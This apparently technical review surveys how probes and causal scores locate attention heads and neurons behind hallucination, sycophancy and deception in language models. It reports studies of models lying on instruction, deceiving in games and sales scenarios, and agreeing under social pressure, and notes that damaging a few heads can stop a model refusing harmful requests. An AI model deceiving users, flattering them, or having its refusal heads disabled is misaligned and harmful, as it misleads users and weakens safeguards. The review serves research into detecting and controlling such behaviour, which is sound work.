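| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

In total, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a close partner outside the selection. The overlap is the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons two selections share divided by the number in at least one of them. For two sets of ten, 0.47 means they share about six. Resampling from the same responses tends to overstate stability, so new data might give less overlap. In the last check, the researchers trained a dense probe, which spreads its weight over many neurons, and compared the selected neurons with the same number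 of top-ranked neurons from the probe. The two lists shared few neurons.

### Why an L1 penalty keeps one of several similar neurons

This instability is what one would expect from an L1 penalty applied to correlated neurons. An L1 probe minimises

prediction error + λ × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_D|)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and w_1 to w_D are the weights of the D neurons. If two neurons always have identical activations, the prediction depends only on the sum of their weights. A weight of 1 on the first neuron, 1 on the second or ½ on each gives the same prediction and the same penalty of λ. Nothing in the formula favours one neuron over the other. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, does favour an equal split, because ½² + ½² is less than 1².

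When the neurons are similar but not identical, the L1 probe has a single solution, which can depend on tiny differences between them. The arithmetic is simplest with squared error, ½(label − prediction)², averaged over the data. For example, two neurons might each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95 with each other. The label is also scaled to a variance of 1, its correlations with the two neurons are 0.62 and 0.60, and λ is 0.30.

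1. Alone, neuron 1 gets a weight of 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32.
2. The covariance of neuron 2 with the remaining error is then 0.60 − 0.95 × 0.32 = 0.296.
3. A neuron gets a weight only if this number is greater than λ. Since 0.296 is less than 0.30, neuron 2 stays at zero.

The probe thus discards neuron 2, although it is almost as informative as neuron 1. In a new sample of a few hundred responses, the two neurons' correlations with the label could easily swap, and neuron 2 would then get all the weight. With an L2 penalty of comparable strength, the probe gives neurons 1 and 2 weights of 0.30 and 0.24, so both would appear in its ranking.

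The scale of a neuron's activations also affects whether it is selected. If two neurons are identical except that one has activations 5% larger, that neuron needs about 5% less weight for the same effect, so its penalty is smaller and it gets all the weight. A neuron may therefore be selected only because its activations are slightly larger than those of a copy.

The correlations in Gemma make this explanation likely but don't prove it. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance, and the shared half might be unrelated to hallucination. For example, both might respond to names, while only one also responds to whether the answer is true. It would also help to know how many randomly chosen neurons have a partner with a correlation above 0.7.

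Probes transferred between question sets give more direct evidence. None of the neurons selected on NQ-Open were also selected on BioASQ, yet the NQ-Open probe achieved an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. At least two separate groups of neurons can therefore be used to detect hallucinations on the same questions, although the BioASQ neurons work better.

Transfer works less well between more distant tasks. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi trained L1 probes on five models in six domains, including law, finance and computer code. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in a different one. Vaddi and Vaddi concluded that each domain has its own hallucination neurons. However, they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including a wrong moral judgement or a missed bug, so the probes may have failed to transfer because the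 domains involve different kinds of error. The selected neurons also varied between random seeds within a domain, with an average overlap of 0.467.

### The suppression result

Cavus and colleagues also set the selected neurons to zero, measured how many questions the model answered correctly, and compared the result with that of zeroing random neurons in the same layers. They used 500 questions per condition and five random seeds.

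| Model and questions | No change | Selected neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Selected neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.482 | 0.490 |
| MedGemma-4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.467 |

They report that the drops in accuracy are statistically significant (p < 0.001 for Gemma and p = 0.026 for MedGemma) and that zeroing random neurons doesn't reproduce them. But the significance test compares zeroing the selected neurons with leaving the model unchanged, not with zeroing random neurons.

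In Gemma, zeroing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half of the 2.4-point drop from zeroing the selected ones. The 1-point difference is five questions out of 500. In MedGemma, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while zeroing random ones raised it by 1.8, so zeroing neurons at random can shift accuracy by more than the effect being tested. Showing that the selected neurons matter more would require comparing them with many random sets on the same questions.

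The p-values may also be too small. McNemar's test uses only the questions whose result changed, and measures whether more of them changed in one direction than in the other. A drop of 0.9 points is four or five questions out of 500, so a p-value of 0.026 would require nearly all the changes to be for the worse. The results from the five seeds were therefore probably pooled for the test. If those seeds reused the same questions, the pooled results aren't independent.

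Even the direction of the effect is hard to interpret. Accuracy fell both when the neurons were zeroed and when they were doubled. If they caused hallucinations, zeroing them should have raised accuracy, so the result looks more like general disruption. The selection also included neurons with negative weights, which predict correct answers, so zeroing the whole set may have mixed opposite effects. In three other models, Vaddi and Vaddi found that zeroing the neurons they selected changed the hallucination rate by only 0.19 points, which wasn't significant.

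### No information, or the same information again

When a probe on a few components does as well as a probe on all of them, researchers often say that the rest add little. This can mean that the rest hold no information about the behaviour, or that they hold the same information as the few.

Mutual information makes the difference precise. I(Y; S) is the number of bits by which knowing the selected components S reduces uncertainty about the behaviour Y. If R stands for the rest, then

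I(Y; S and R) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; R | S)

The last term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much R adds once S is known. A value close to zero means that R adds little to S, but it does not determine I(Y; R), the information that R holds about Y on its own.

For example, suppose a model gives in to the user half the time, and an internal signal matches its final behaviour in 90% of cases. Ten heads each copy this signal, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. A single head matches the behaviour in 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 89.2% of cases, which gives 0.51 bits of information about the behaviour out of a possible 1. All ten together recover the signal almost perfectly, but they can't correct its errors, so they match the behaviour in about 90% of cases and give 0.53 bits.

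After a researcher selects head A, the other nine heads add only 0.02 bits. Without A, though, those nine still provide 0.53 bits, slightly more than A does alone. The table compares them with nine heads that carry no information, and with nine that are each right 89.2% of the time but make errors independently of one another and of A.

| The other nine heads | Bits they hold alone | Bits they add to A | Accuracy with A alone | With all ten | Without A |
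|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold nothing | 0 | 0 | 89.2% | 89.2% | 50% |
| Copy the same signal | 0.53 | 0.02 | 89.2% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Make independent errors | 0.99 | 0.49 | 89.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The first two rows look almost the same when A is kept and the others are added. Removing A and training a new probe on the others shows the difference.

In real models, the remaining heads or neurons often seem to carry the same information as the top few. When classifiers use attention to a passage, one with only the ten best heads matches the full classifier, so the other heads add little. Yet the 500 weakest heads reach about 90% by themselves. The test is imperfect because the two groups come from different rankings and might overlap.

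A similar result holds for grammar. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained L1 probes to tell ordinary sentences from ones with words added, deleted or shuffled. Their "neurons" are entries of the hidden states of all layers. About ten of these, or 0.01%, were enough for a probe to work well on a separate test of grammar. But random sets of the same size also performed well above chance, on average over 30 draws, and the selected entries had a clear advantage only when the sets were very small. They conclude that the signal is spread across most layers, with a disproportionate share in a few entries.

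How necessary the remaining neurons appear also depends on how researchers test them. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish human writing from AI writing. It compared a new probe trained only on a chosen set of neurons with the original dense probe after all other neurons had been fixed at their averages. The new probe was at most 1.2 points more accurate on text from GPT-4, Mistral and LLaMA, but 3.6 to 4.7 points more accurate on text from Cohere's model and two base models, which had no instruction tuning. The original probe relied on neurons that a new probe didn't need, so fixing those neurons without retraining the probe would make them look more necessary for detection than they are.

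### What probe accuracy leaves open

A probe can predict a behaviour accurately by detecting one of its consequences. The heads that best predicted sycophancy in Gemma attended mostly to the user's objection and to phrases such as "My apologies" in the model's own reply. If the probe reads activations after such a phrase, it may only detect that the model has already given in. This would also explain why probes did well even in early layers.

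A probe can also pick up something that merely accompanies the behaviour. Gao et al. and Cavus et al. trained their probes on questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, and those two groups probably differ in other ways, such as how common the names in them are. A neuron that responds to rare names would then predict hallucination even if it had no part in producing the false answer. Testing on new questions doesn't rule this out if the model is also wrong more often on the ones with rare names.

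Even if the information is about the right thing, the model may not use it. Li, Patel and colleagues found a gap of 40 percentage points between how accurately a probe recognised true answers and how often the model, LLaMA-7B, gave them. Recognising an answer is easier than producing one, but the gap still shows that a model can contain information about the truth when its own answer is false.

Steering gives some evidence about whether a model uses a signal, but a failure is ambiguous because the direction that best separates two behaviours needn't be the one that later layers use. For example, a probe may subtract neuron B only to cancel noise in neuron A. Steering with that probe then lowers B as well as raising A, even though B doesn't carry the signal. So the feed-forward blocks might contribute to sycophancy even though steering them with the probe's weights did little. Li, Patel and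 colleagues also tried the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, which avoids this problem because the noise averages out.

Successful steering is also ambiguous, because it can push activations outside their normal range. It shows that later layers respond to a large push along a direction, but not that ordinary variation along that direction determines the model's behaviour.

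## Few heads or neurons that change the output

Because a model may not use the information a probe finds, researchers also score components by their effect on the output. As with probes, a few heads usually score high and hundreds score near zero. But there are several kinds of causal score, and they can rank different heads highest.

### How causal scores work

Let m be the quantity of interest, usually the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. The simplest score for a head is the drop in m when a researcher ablates it:

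ablation effect = m(normal run) − m(run with the head ablated)

Activation patching uses two prompts, x and x′, that differ only in a detail that changes the answer. Tan and colleagues, who ranked the heads of Qwen3-1.7B this way, divide the change in m from patching a head by the difference between the two prompts:

effect of head h = [m(x) − m(x with h's output from x′)] / [m(x) − m(x′)]

An effect of 0 means that patching the head made no difference, and an effect of 1 means that it did as much as changing the prompt. If the logit difference is 4 on x and −4 on x′, and patching a head lowers it from 4 to 2, the head's effect is 2/8, or 0.25. The effect measures only what differs between the prompts, so a head whose output is essential but the same on both has an effect of 0.

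Ablation and patching take one run per component, which is manageable for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B but slow for its 458,752 neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It takes one run on each prompt and a backward pass, which calculates how steeply m changes with each activation:

estimated change in m = (activation on x′ − activation on x) · (slope of m at x)

The estimate is exact only if m responds linearly to the head's output. Suppose that output is a single number a, which is 0 on x and 3 on x′, and a later ReLU neuron adds max(0, a − 1) to the logit difference m. Patching in the value from x′ raises m by 2. But the slope of m at a = 0 is zero, so the estimated change is zero.

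A fourth method needs only one ordinary run and no intervention. Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector u, and its logit is the dot product of u with the final residual stream, apart from the normalisation step. Since the stream is a sum, a head with output o_h contributes

direct contribution = (u_right − u_wrong) · o_h

to the logit difference. These contributions add up, which ablation effects generally don't. However, they leave out everything a head does by way of later components.

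Suppose head A finds the relevant word and passes it to head B, which then adds 3 units to the logit difference. Ablating either head removes all 3 units, so the ablation effects add up to 6. Projection attributes all 3 units to B and none to A. A ranking by ablation can therefore count one chain of heads several times, while a ranking by projection can miss the start of the chain.

Path patching can trace such a chain because it changes only what one head sends to another. Tan and colleagues used it to find heads like A. To find heads like B, they patched one head at a time and held the outputs of all later heads fixed, which kept those heads from making up for the change, as they sometimes do in a normal run. This measures what a head contributes directly. Tan and colleagues call it a measure of "causal necessity", but the model might still perform the task without that head.

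### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a set of components together, let M be all the components, C the chosen set, and m(S) the value of m when only the components in S work normally and the rest are ablated. If ∅ is the empty set, then

faithfulness of C = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness of C = [m(M without C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A faithfulness of 1 means that the chosen set C produces the whole effect by itself. For completeness, lower values are better, and 0 means that the rest of the model produces none of the effect without C.

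Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the full model and 1 with everything ablated. If it is 4 with only the chosen heads working, faithfulness is 3/4. If it is 3 with only the other heads working, completeness is 2/4. The two values add up to more than 1, so each group can partly replace the other. If the effect needed both groups at once, both values could be 0.

The values also depend on what M includes. A researcher who ablates all but the chosen heads and leaves every feed-forward block intact has shown only that those heads are enough when the feed-forward blocks are working.

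### From head pruning to retrieval heads

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea that models don't need all their heads to two 2019 studies that began with machine translation. Voita, Talbot and colleagues trained gates that could switch heads off. They found heads that specialised in position, syntax or rare words, and could remove most of the others with little loss of quality. Michel, Levy and Neubig ranked heads by an importance score and found that a small fraction accounted for most of the performance on many tasks. Both studies measured performance on whole tasks, so their results don't show which heads served a particular behaviour.

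In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied a much narrower task, in which GPT-2 small has to supply the right name in the sentences about John and Mary. Using path patching, they found a circuit of 26 heads, 18% of the model's 144, and sorted them into seven groups by function. Their completeness test was stricter than the formula above. For any group of heads K in the circuit, the circuit without K should perform about as well as the full model without K. Chen and colleagues have since found different sub-networks that do the same task.

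In 2024, Wu, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that retrieve facts from long prompts. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long text and asked the model about it. A head scored a point whenever its strongest attention fell on a token in the needle and the model then wrote that same token. A small share of heads, which they called retrieval heads, scored well. Because the score counts only copied tokens, it can miss heads that retrieve information without copying.

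### Twenty-nine critical heads in Qwen3-1.7B

Tan and colleagues wanted to replace most of a model's attention heads with a more efficient kind, so they needed to know which ones to keep. They hid an answer in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, made a second version with a different answer of the same length, and patched between the two. They used five kinds of retrieval task, with eight pairs of prompts for each.

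Of the 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B, 29 had an average effect of at least 0.01, and Tan and colleagues call these critical. Another 407 had an effect below 0.005, and the remaining 12 were in between. The critical heads were scattered through the model, and ten layers contained both a critical head and several with almost no effect. The Gini index within a layer ranged from 0.40 to 0.92, so the effect was concentrated in fewer heads in some layers than in others.

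Knocking out the top 1% of heads, or four to five, reduced retrieval from nearly perfect to a small fraction. But the knockout replaced each head's output with its output on the other version of the prompt, which contained a different answer. Part of the drop may come from inserting a wrong answer rather than losing the right one. Mean ablation would separate these effects.

Replacing heads also tests the ranking. Tan and colleagues kept a quarter of the heads (112) and converted the rest to linear attention, which compresses the text so far into a fixed-size memory. They then retrained the model and tested it on prompts of up to 32,000 tokens.

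| Heads kept | How they were chosen | Accuracy, simpler retrieval | Accuracy, harder retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | Highest scores in the whole model | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| 112 | The same positions in every layer | 85.6% | 27.4% |
| 112 | At random from the whole model | 59.4% | 16.6% |
| 56 | Highest scores in the whole model | 81.4% | 17.9% |
| 45 | Highest scores in the whole model | 89.1% | 18.7% |

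The ranking clearly helps, but the last two rows suggest that heads other than the 29 critical ones also matter. Keeping 56 heads left room for all 29 and 27 more, yet accuracy on the harder tasks fell by more than half. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the ranking was also based on general ability, so some of the 29 may have been removed. Accuracy was also slightly higher with 45 heads than with 56, so retraining probably adds some random variation.

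### Where a head looks and what it writes

A head's attention pattern shows where it gets information, but not what it does with it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* gives an example in which the model has to infer the name "Yuki" from a mention of the Eiffel Tower. One head gives the Eiffel Tower an attention weight of 0.30 but writes almost nothing in the direction of "Yuki". Another gives it a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". A score based on attention ranks the first head higher, although only the second helps with the answer.

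The paper's own score uses projection. If a_j is the attention that a head pays to token j, and w_j is what the head would write if it attended only to that token, then token j contributes

c_j = a_j × (u_answer · w_j)

to the answer's logit. The head's score is the sum of c_j over the needle minus the sum over the rest of the prompt, scaled down to the needle's length. A head that pushes towards the answer whatever it reads therefore gets a score near zero.

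The next test compared several rankings of heads on Qwen3-8B, using questions whose answers share no words with the needle. The researchers ablated each head by replacing its query, the vector that determines which tokens the head attends to, with an average query. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The intact model scored 0.401.

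| Ranking used to choose the heads | 5 heads ablated | 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the answer's logit | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copying score of 2024, from copying tasks | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copying score of 2024, from the new questions | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the result between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating 50 heads can therefore destroy the ability or leave most of it intact, depending on which heads are chosen. Someone who chose heads only by copying score might have concluded that this kind of retrieval is spread widely across the model.

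The copying score and the new score differ in more than their use of attention, so the paper also tested a version of the new score with c_j replaced by a_j. Ablating the 50 heads with the highest attention scores reduced ROUGE-L to 0.148 in Qwen3-8B, so much of the improvement comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the prompt. The logit-based score isn't always better. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating 20 heads chosen by attention reduced ROUGE-L to 0.118, while ablating 20 chosen by logit contribution reduced it only to 0.369. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, ablating the heads chosen by the old copying score did more damage in three of the six models.

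Activation patching produced yet another list, whose top ten heads included only two of the top ten by logit contribution in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. The paper concludes that its top heads work as a group and need not be important individually. That fits the results, since ablating the whole group does great damage. But it also means that which heads count as a model's "retrieval heads" depends on the scoring method.

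### Heads that seem to do nothing

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked for heads that a model can do without. Researchers have often treated heads that put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt as inactive, but this is an unreliable test. Many heads attend mostly to that token, which usually has little meaning, and such a head can still have a large output. Because a head's output is a weighted average of vectors, it can also be small for other reasons, such as when all the vectors are short.

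One study compared 12 scores for identifying inactive attention heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. Some scores used attention, while others used the length of the vectors or of the head's output. For each MMLU question, the researchers set to zero the heads that a score marked as inactive. They then looked for the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's.

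| Model | First-token attention | Best of the other 11 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The comparison favours the last column, because for each model it uses whichever of 11 scores did best on the same benchmark. Still, one of those scores, the average length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer, ranked first overall in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13.

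The scores also differed in which heads they marked as inactive. When each marked about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the two most similar lists had an overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.58, equivalent to two lists of 100 heads with about 73 in common. Most pairs of lists overlapped less.

The 12% is an average over inputs, and the researchers chose the heads separately for each input. A head that does nothing on a history question may be active on a chemistry question, so the result doesn't mean that anyone could permanently delete 12% of a model's heads.

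### Two heads that oppose a false statement

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied what GPT-2 does when a prompt contradicts a fact it has learned. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They used 10,000 such prompts, all about facts that GPT-2 completes correctly when the false statement is left out. GPT-2 gave the false answer to 96% of these prompts.

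One study projected the output of every head onto the difference between the false answer and the true one. Two heads in the last two layers accounted for 33% and 37% of the total contribution towards the true answer. That total excludes the heads that favour the false answer, which the model usually gives. Ablating the two heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, or from about 413 prompts to 65.

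Both heads attend to the word "Google" and lower its logit, but they do little to raise the logit of "Apple". They counteract other heads that copy words from the prompt, and don't seem to recall who made the iPhone. A ranking can thus correctly identify the heads that shift the output towards the true answer without showing how they do it.

Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by five. The share of true answers rose from 4% to about 50%, although this changed only two attention weights per prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, doing the same to three heads raised the share from 30% to about 50%. They tried four multipliers and kept the one that produced the most true answers, but picking the best of four can't explain such a large increase. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated the analysis and confirmed that a few heads dominate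 in both models.

### From honest answers to lies

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether statements were true or false, after instructing it either to be honest or to lie. They then patched each head's average activation from the lying runs into the honest runs. Most heads had little or no effect on their own. The few with a large effect were concentrated in layers 13 to 15.

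Next, they patched the top heads together, increasing the number from one to 30. Patching a handful produced most of the effect on the model's answers, while patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect. But if the random heads came from the whole model, only about three in 30 would be from layers 13 to 15, so drawing them from the same layers as the top heads would be a stricter comparison.

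The experiment shows that a few heads can push an honest run towards lying. Showing that a lying run depends on them would require patching honest activations into that run.

Patching the top heads also changed how the model represented truth. In honest runs, true and false statements differ along a direction in the residual stream, and in lying runs this direction gradually turns until it is nearly reversed. The more heads Yang and colleagues patched, the more the direction turned and the more the answers changed. They interpret this as a sign that the two changes have a common cause, not as proof that the turning produces the lie.

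### Choosing a set once and testing it elsewhere

Merrill and Srivastava (2026) selected heads more carefully in *The Point of No Return*. They studied four reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, in five situations where deception helps the model but nobody asks for it. In Bluff, a card game, the model places cards face down and announces their rank. The others involve guiding someone through a maze, recommending an investment, selling a used car and negotiating a job offer. The rules of each situation determine what counts as deceptive, so no human has to judge.

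They first looked for the point at which a model commits to deceiving. They cut off its reasoning after a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. If adding one sentence raised the rate by more than 30 percentage points, they treated that sentence as the point of commitment.

The search for heads then had four steps:

1. At each commitment, pair the deceptive sentence with an honest one that the model wrote from the same starting point.
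2. Rank all heads by attribution patching, which estimates how much less likely the deceptive sentence becomes when a head gets its activation from the honest one.
3. On validation examples from Bluff, patch the top-ranked heads for real and find the smallest set that at least halves the probability of the deceptive sentence.
4. Freeze the set, then test it on new examples from Bluff and on the four other situations.

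| Model | Heads selected | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 | 0.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32 | 4.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64 | 3.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 | 8.3% |

All four sizes are powers of two, so the search probably didn't try sizes in between. A set of 20 heads might have been enough where the table lists 32.

On new examples from Bluff, patching the selected heads reduced the probability by 45.5% to 75.4%, depending on the model. All the sets had reached 50% on the validation examples, so at least one did slightly worse on new data, as expected after selection. In the other four situations, patching reduced the probability by 30.7% to 77.3%, so the heads aren't specific to card games.

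Merrill and Srivastava compared each set of heads with four controls of the same size. Random heads, including random heads from the same layers, usually reduced the probability by less than 15%, though by about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. Patching the selected heads with activations from unrelated deceptive sentences worked less well than patching them with honest activations in every model. The last control added an average deceptive direction to the same heads, which should not make a deceptive sentence less likely. Its effect was 1.1% to 21.1% in most models but 50.6% in GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 77.3% for the honest activations. A large part of the effect in that model may therefore come from disturbing these heads.

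The percentages refer to the geometric mean of the token probabilities, a kind of average per token. Halving it makes a 15-token sentence 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times less likely. This applies to only one sentence, and the model could still deceive in other words. None of the four controls uses a second deceptive sentence from the same starting point. If activations from such a sentence reduced the first one's probability as much as the honest activations do, the heads would be carrying the sentence's wording rather than the choice to deceive.

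Merrill and Srivastava also tested the behaviour itself, in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They added the average difference between honest and deceptive activations to the selected heads while the model wrote its next 50 tokens. The rate of deception fell in all five situations, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. They regard this effect as a lower bound, because the model can revert to deception once the steering stops. The effect is still much weaker than the one on single sentences.

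The results also cover only the deceptive runs that contained a sudden commitment, which ranged from 16% in GPT-OSS-20B to 58% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In the rest, the rate rose more gradually or was high from the start. In the maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, so some of the "lies" may be mistakes.

### What the small effects add up to

Small causal effects, like small neuron outputs, can add up to more than the large ones.

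Suppose a model has 1,000 heads whose effects add up. The top 20 contribute 2 units each, and the other 980 contribute 0.05 each. Each top head contributes 40 times as much as each of the others, so a plot of the contributions from largest to smallest would drop sharply after the 20th head.

| Group | Heads | Units each | Units in total | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top heads | 20 | 2 | 40 | 45% |
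| All the others | 980 | 0.05 | 49 | 55% |

The top 20 heads have a faithfulness of 45%, and 55% of the effect remains without them. Reaching 80% of the effect takes 644 heads. Yet several common tests would make the top 20 appear to account for all of it.

- **A threshold for single heads.** Each of the 980 contributes less than 0.06% of the total, so a cutoff of 1% would mark all of them as unimportant.
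- **A comparison with random heads.** Twenty random heads contribute an average of 1.8 units, so ablating the top 20 does about 22 times as much damage.
- **A test of right and wrong answers.** If the model needs more than 50 units to answer correctly, ablating the top 20 leaves 49 and the answer is lost. But ablating the other 980 leaves 40, so the answer is lost then too.

Measurement error makes the small heads even harder to detect. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 units, a single head's score of 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. But the errors largely cancel in the sum, so the total for the 980 heads is 49 units with a standard deviation of 3.1. Ablating the small heads as a group can therefore reveal an effect that is undetectable when they are tested one at a time.

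The thresholds for Qwen3-1.7B could have the same problem. The 407 heads below 0.005 could have a combined effect of up to about 2, twice that of changing the prompt. The true sum is probably much smaller, but an average of 0.0025 per head would bring it to 1. Even smaller averages can add up to a large effect for neurons, because there are so many of them. If each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B contributed 0.0001 units, together they would contribute 46.

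The search for inactive heads provides some evidence that small effects add up in real models. Its best scoring methods mostly identified inactive heads by their small outputs, yet most models lost more than 1% of their accuracy before a fifth of the heads had been removed.

Testing all the remaining heads at once is harder, because ablating 980 of 1,000 heads disrupts the model so much that almost any ability might fail. Researchers can instead remove the lowest-ranked heads in growing groups and compare each group with random heads from the same layers. If performance falls steadily as the groups grow, the low-ranked heads matter collectively, even if removing any one of them has little effect.

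## Whether the selected components are needed, specific or unique

Rankings score heads or neurons one at a time, so they can't show how components work together. Whether a model needs a component depends on what else could do the same job. A needed component may matter just as much for unrelated inputs, and a set that produces the behaviour may be one of many that can.

### Two components that each get half

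Suppose a behaviour depends on two components. If either is enough by itself (an OR gate), the effects of ablating each one separately add up to 0%. If both are required (an AND gate), the effects add up to 200%. If each independently supplies half of the behaviour, they add up to 100%.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among its players, always gives shares that add up to the whole effect. It adds the components one at a time, records how much each contributes on arrival, and averages over all possible orders. If v(S) is the share of the behaviour that remains when only the components in S work, then A's value is

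½ × [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

| Model | v(A) | v(B) | v(A and B) | Effect of ablating A | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both are required | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Each supplies half | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

When either component is enough, A contributes everything if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. When both are required, A contributes nothing if it comes first and everything if it comes second. A's average contribution over the two orders is one half in both cases.

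The Shapley value therefore does not show how robust the behaviour is. A fault in A would have no effect in the first model, destroy the behaviour in the second and halve it in the third. An interaction term, v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither), distinguishes these cases. It is −100% when either component is enough, +100% when both are required and 0 when they work independently.

The Shapley value can also make each component's contribution look trivial when many components are redundant. If 100 heads could each do the whole job alone, each would get 1% of the credit, the same as if each did a hundredth of the job.

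An exact calculation needs a measurement for every subset, which takes 4,096 runs for 12 components and 2¹⁰²⁴ for the heads of Llama-3.1-8B. In practice, researchers have to sample subsets or score components one at a time. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) tried to find the connections that GPT-2 uses to answer one prompt about John and Mary. The 1,000 connections with the highest individual scores recovered less than half of the model's performance on an average prompt. Wu and Barez attribute this partly to noise in the scores and partly to individual scores not capturing combined effects.

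### Components that take over

In the "either is enough" model, both components always contribute. A trained network can also contain components that take over only after others are ablated. Chen and colleagues describe two well-known cases. In GPT-2, Wang, Variengien and colleagues found backup heads that do little in a normal run but supply the right name when the main heads are ablated. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported that another component took over the function of an important head or layer when they ablated it, which they named the Hydra effect.

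Both are examples of self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one during the same forward pass. This can happen because later components depend on the outputs of earlier ones.

For example, suppose a main head adds 3 units to the logit difference and a backup adds 0.5. If a researcher ablates the main head, the backup's output rises to 2.5. The total falls only from 3.5 to 2.5, so the main head's ablation effect is 1, although it contributed 3. Ablating only the backup lowers the total by 0.5, and ablating both lowers it by 3.5, more than twice the sum of the separate effects.

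Behaviours without such backups are more fragile. If a model relies on a few heads to refuse harmful requests, damaging those heads can stop it from refusing, but randomly dropping heads during training makes the model spread the behaviour over more heads.

### Six sycophancy heads ablated together

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) ablated groups of heads in Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model from Google. They described 948 situations with social pressure to agree, such as a manager asking for approval of a misleading report. The model had to respond as one of three characters. One agrees out of warmth, another to win approval and the third to avoid conflict. They measured each ablation's effect by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the model's next-token predictions stay the same and grows as they change.

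| Character agrees | Six heads: sum of separate effects | Six heads together | Ratio | Ten heads: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of warmth | 0.0322 | 0.0057 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| To win approval | 0.0138 | 0.0023 | 0.17 | 1.48 |
| To avoid conflict | 0.0170 | 0.0041 | 0.24 | 1.27 |

Ablating the six top heads together had an effect only 0.17 to 0.24 times the sum of their separate effects. We would expect a ratio below 1 if the heads were all required for the same thing. Two such heads would give a ratio of 0.5, and six equally important ones would give 1/6, or 0.17. Jain and colleagues instead conclude that the six heads compensate for one another, but heads that can replace one another should have small separate effects and a large joint one, as in the backup example.

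Even that doesn't fit one result for the warm character, where ablating one head in layer 22 had an effect of 0.011, but ablating it together with another head in the same layer had an effect of only 0.004. The second ablation undid part of the first one's effect, so the two heads seem to push the output in partly opposite directions.

The KL divergence also makes the ratios hard to interpret because, for small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change. Two equal changes in the same direction have four times the effect of one, which gives a ratio of 2 even if the two heads work independently. Changes in unrelated directions give a ratio of 1, and changes that cancel give 0. The ratio of 0.96 for ten heads is therefore not good evidence that they act independently.

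Removing the ten heads together had 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of removing a whole layer, so they account for little of what the model computes.

### Enough to cause a behaviour but not needed for it

Jain and colleagues also tested directions in the residual stream. For each character, they found the eight directions that best captured how its activations differed from those of a neutral character. Adding these to a neutral run at layer 18 reproduced on average 98% of the change in behaviour for the character who seeks approval, 86% for the warm one and 40% for the one who avoids conflict. Only the first average is reliable, because the results for the other two characters varied enormously between situations.

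Removing the directions from a run with the character hardly changed the predictions. Even removing 32 directions never had more than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer. So the directions are enough to produce much of the behaviour, at least for one character, but the model doesn't seem to need them.

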